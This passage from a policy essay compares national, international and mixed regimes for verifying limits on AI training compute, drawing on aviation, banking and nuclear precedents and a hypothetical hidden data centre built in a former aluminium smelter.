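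Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement would encourage smuggling, bar some countries from a powerful technology that others may have, and antagonise China. The first version would probably include only American allies, which would make it easier to start but leave it without inspectors in China, the country the United States most wants to check. However, the agreement would give China a way to earn access to the best chips, which current American controls do not.

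The United States could also apply the same pressure alone. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, urged BIS to make importing countries, including allies, uphold US export controls or face strict import limits (*Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The two approaches might affect a Malaysian data centre in much the same way, but an international certificate could give Malaysia's government a vote on the standard and a right of appeal.

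### Airlines and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards and audits the national authorities that license airlines and pilots. It can't ground an aircraft, but countries use its standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets the standards and can restrict that country's airlines if it doesn't. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

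Thailand's aviation safety case shows how an international body can audit while national agencies impose restrictions. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in how the Thai regulator certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had barred Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a warning in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai authorities then recertified the country's airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The FAA decides its ratings independently and did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

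Banking has a similar system with an even weaker legal basis. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the leading industrial democracies in 1989, has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members assess one another's controls on money laundering, checking both whether the laws exist and whether the controls work. FATF puts countries on a "grey list" if they have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests FATF and ICAO as models for AI, partly because both sometimes check how countries enforce their rules.

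National regulators put the list into practice. After FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), told the businesses it supervises about the additions and instructed them to keep up with the list. Banks then look harder at customers from those countries, which costs the countries money. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

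Governments generally make the changes needed to get off FATF's list. The United Arab Emirates, now a major buyer of AI chips, did so in just under two years. FATF removed South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso in October 2025 after they completed their action plans (FATF, 2025). South Africa had been on the list for 32 months. FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026, after successful visits to both countries (FATF, 2026).

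FATF has been much gentler with the United States. In 2016 its assessors gave the country their lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF has never put it on the grey list. A body that certified AI regulation would probably be just as cautious with the United States.

### Inspecting chips while governments keep the penalties

In nuclear trade, by contrast, the seller's government licenses exports and decides whether to continue them, while the IAEA inspects the buyer's nuclear material. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material, including material obtained elsewhere. Trager and colleagues also point to a "no undercut" policy, under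 which one supplier does not sell what another has refused, a rule that the Wassenaar Arrangement lacks.

BIS would license the order of 1,000 B200s to Malaysia on the condition that the data centre registered each chip and admitted international inspectors. If the inspectors found chips missing, they would tell the government of every country that exports AI chips. BIS could then stop further sales, and Malaysian prosecutors could charge the owner. MOFCOM could attach the same condition to exports of Huawei's chips, so that one inspection served both governments. International inspectors would relieve BIS's few officers abroad, who are already overstretched, and Malaysia might accept an inspector from a body it belonged to more readily than an American official.

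These inspectors would learn more about the chips than an auditor who mainly examines a regulator, but they would need access to the data centre, which brings the risks to trade secrets that certification avoids. Belfield describes the two approaches as points on a spectrum, and an agency could certify most countries while inspecting only their largest data centres.

The rule's effectiveness would still depend on the suppliers, who could grant exemptions. In 2008 the United States urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the inspection requirement, and the group did so, although India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American president who wanted to sell chips to a friendly country that refused inspectors could press for a similar exemption.

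### What to build first

The appendix to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out six stages, which they call a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese presidents would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Both governments would start tracking chips and funding research on verification. They would then open secure channels, tell each other the locations of their data centres every year, and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The agreement and its technical body would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

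The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 cover only parts of the first two stages. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. That would be an easy next step, because neither government would have to accept a limit first.

In the scenario *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues later wrote that the reverse order might be better. The simplest rule could come first, requiring companies to temporarily stop improving their frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers. More flexible rules could follow, such as one that lets a company use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

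Starting with domestic audits would also give auditors practice in checking how a company uses its compute, which no international body has ever done. However, some of the methods would not transfer to international inspections, because an American auditor can use subpoenas and American courts, while a Chinese inspector in Texas could not.

The available technology is another reason to start with national regulation. Ansari finds that a national regulator could already use cloud companies' billing records and could soon require identity checks on their customers. Several of the tools most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters inside chips, are still years away. Ansari therefore recommends domestic regulation first, then agreements between two countries, then a treaty with many members, and compares this sequence with the history of nuclear controls.

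That comparison is only partly right, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first American and Soviet agreements limiting long-range missiles. The history of nuclear inspections is a closer precedent. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors under agreements that let American inspectors visit them. In 1963 it began handing those inspections over to the IAEA, starting with Japan. BIS could hand over its end-use checks in the same way, and the buyers' obligations would already be in their contracts.

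Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, governments would deal with the largest clusters first. They would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips from the day the agreement took effect, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest clusters, down to 16 chips, could take two years. The first-day target is realistic only if national agencies already know where the chips are, so Scher and colleagues want them to track every cluster above 1,000 chips before anyone signs.

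### Do early controls make an agreement harder to reach?

Starting with national controls may turn the rival country against an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American chip controls produced "no winners, many losers" and dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China. Chinese leaders who see export controls as an attempt to hold their country back have little reason to trust an American plan for inspections. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the development of the rival's chip industry.

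A larger Chinese chip industry would also make inspections harder. According to IAPS, TSMC reportedly made enough components for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C processors, despite American sanctions. Together, those processors would match about 355,000 Nvidia B200s in peak speed. To find them, inspectors would need Huawei's sales records rather than Nvidia's. An American-led registry can cover less as China makes more of its own chips.

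Supporters of early controls reply that an agreement would need the records those controls create, which is their best argument. Licences, customs declarations and the monthly reports required by BIS's remote-access rule show who bought chips and where the chips went. Without such records, inspectors would have little to compare with each government's declaration. American and Chinese officials would still have to agree to share these records, which are now confidential.

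Export controls could also push chipmakers to develop technology that an international agreement would use later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible path. Chipmakers first add sealed enclosures and secure processors because customers want to protect their models and the United States requires better security for exports. Governments later open the designs to foreign experts, take sample chips apart to look for hidden flaws, and put the whole system under an international body. But the expected export requirements came from the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration abandoned a month after the paper came out. The path now depends more on commercial demand or a new rule.

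The claim about bargaining power is weaker. Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A lead would give American developers some room to slow down, and Washington could offer Beijing access to chips, but it has not told Beijing what limits on training would earn that access. Washington has also eased some controls in talks about trade and rare earths, and it can't offer the same concession again in return for inspections.

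The Cold War suggests that export controls and agreements can coexist. CoCom's embargo was in force when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their missile treaties of 1972 and 1987. But those treaties did not require the West to supply anything it was withholding, whereas China would probably ask for chips in exchange for accepting a limit on AI training.

### A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips

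Suppose a company obtains 100,000 B200s through dozens of resellers and installs them in a former aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines. The host country makes no advanced chips, and its government thinks the site still produces metal. The chips cost about $5 billion. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^24 operations in three hours and 10^26 in 13 days.

The table compares enforcement by BIS, by the agency in the MIRI agreement, and under a version of the Secure Chips Agreement in which inspectors can also visit data centres. It assumes the host belongs to whichever agreement applies. "Precedent" means an existing agency has done something closely comparable, and "conjecture" means none has.

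| | National | International | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would notice?** | BIS or US intelligence, from sales records, satellites or a tip-off. *Precedent: Megaspeed* | The agency, from members' intelligence (*precedent: North Korea*) or its chip register (*conjecture*) | Auditors who could not find registered chips. *Conjecture* |
| **Who could enter?** | The host's police, with BIS officers if the host agreed. *Precedent: Singapore, 2025* | Inspectors at 24 hours' notice, if the US and China both agreed. *Conjecture* | The host's regulator, with international inspectors. *Precedent for declared nuclear sites; conjecture for a hidden data centre* |
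| **Who would decide?** | The US government. *Precedent: the Entity List* | The US and China, by consensus. *Conjecture* | The international body on the host's certificate, and each exporting country on its own sales. *Precedent: Thai airlines* |
| **What penalty could follow?** | Loss of American chips, and prosecution of anyone within reach. *Precedent* | Sanctions or an attack (*precedent: Iran*), or surrender of the chips (*conjecture outside a defeated country*) | A halt to chip sales to the whole country, and prosecution by the host. *Precedent in nuclear trade; conjecture for chips* |

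Satellites might not distinguish an aluminium smelter from a data centre, because both give off heat and use a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors to smelters. A smelter would be suspicious if it received no alumina, its raw material, or if it hired dozens of network technicians.

Missing chips could give an earlier warning. If 100,000 of the 10 million chips in the registry were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would probably discover that at least one was gone. That would lead investigators to the reseller who last held the chip, though it would not reveal the smelter. BIS already investigates this way, but it has to request sales records from each company separately.

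BIS can act alone and quickly, but it can't enter the smelter without the host's consent. If the host refused, BIS could stop new chips from reaching it, though the chips already there would keep running. BIS would also be punishing the smuggling, not the training.

Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors could arrive before anyone could remove a cluster of 100,000 chips. But if the accuser first asked for an explanation, the cluster could exceed the agreement's training limit many times over before the host had to answer.

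Certification is even slower. ICAO took five months after auditing Thailand to issue a public warning. The mixed arrangement would therefore need an emergency rule that let BIS and other export agencies suspend sales immediately, with the international body reviewing the evidence afterwards. Even then, the penalty would fall on every data centre in the host country, including innocent ones. That would give honest companies a reason to report the smelter, but the penalty would be hard to defend if the host's government had also been deceived.

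Only a mechanism in the chips themselves could stop the training remotely without an attack. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless they regularly install an approved update, for example every three months. If the authorities withheld updates from missing chips, the smelter could still finish six training runs of 10^26 operations in those three months. With weekly updates, it could perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations before the chips stopped. No such chips are on sale. Several states would probably want to share control of the updates, which Petrie and colleagues include as an option.

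If the smelter secretly works for the American or Chinese government, that government could veto the inspection under the MIRI agreement, even though the site is in another country. Under the mixed arrangement, the other members could withdraw the host's certificate despite that government's opposition if they had enough votes. But they would then have to decide whether to withdraw that government's own certificate as well. If the government were American, they would be threatening to withhold chips from the country that designs most of them.
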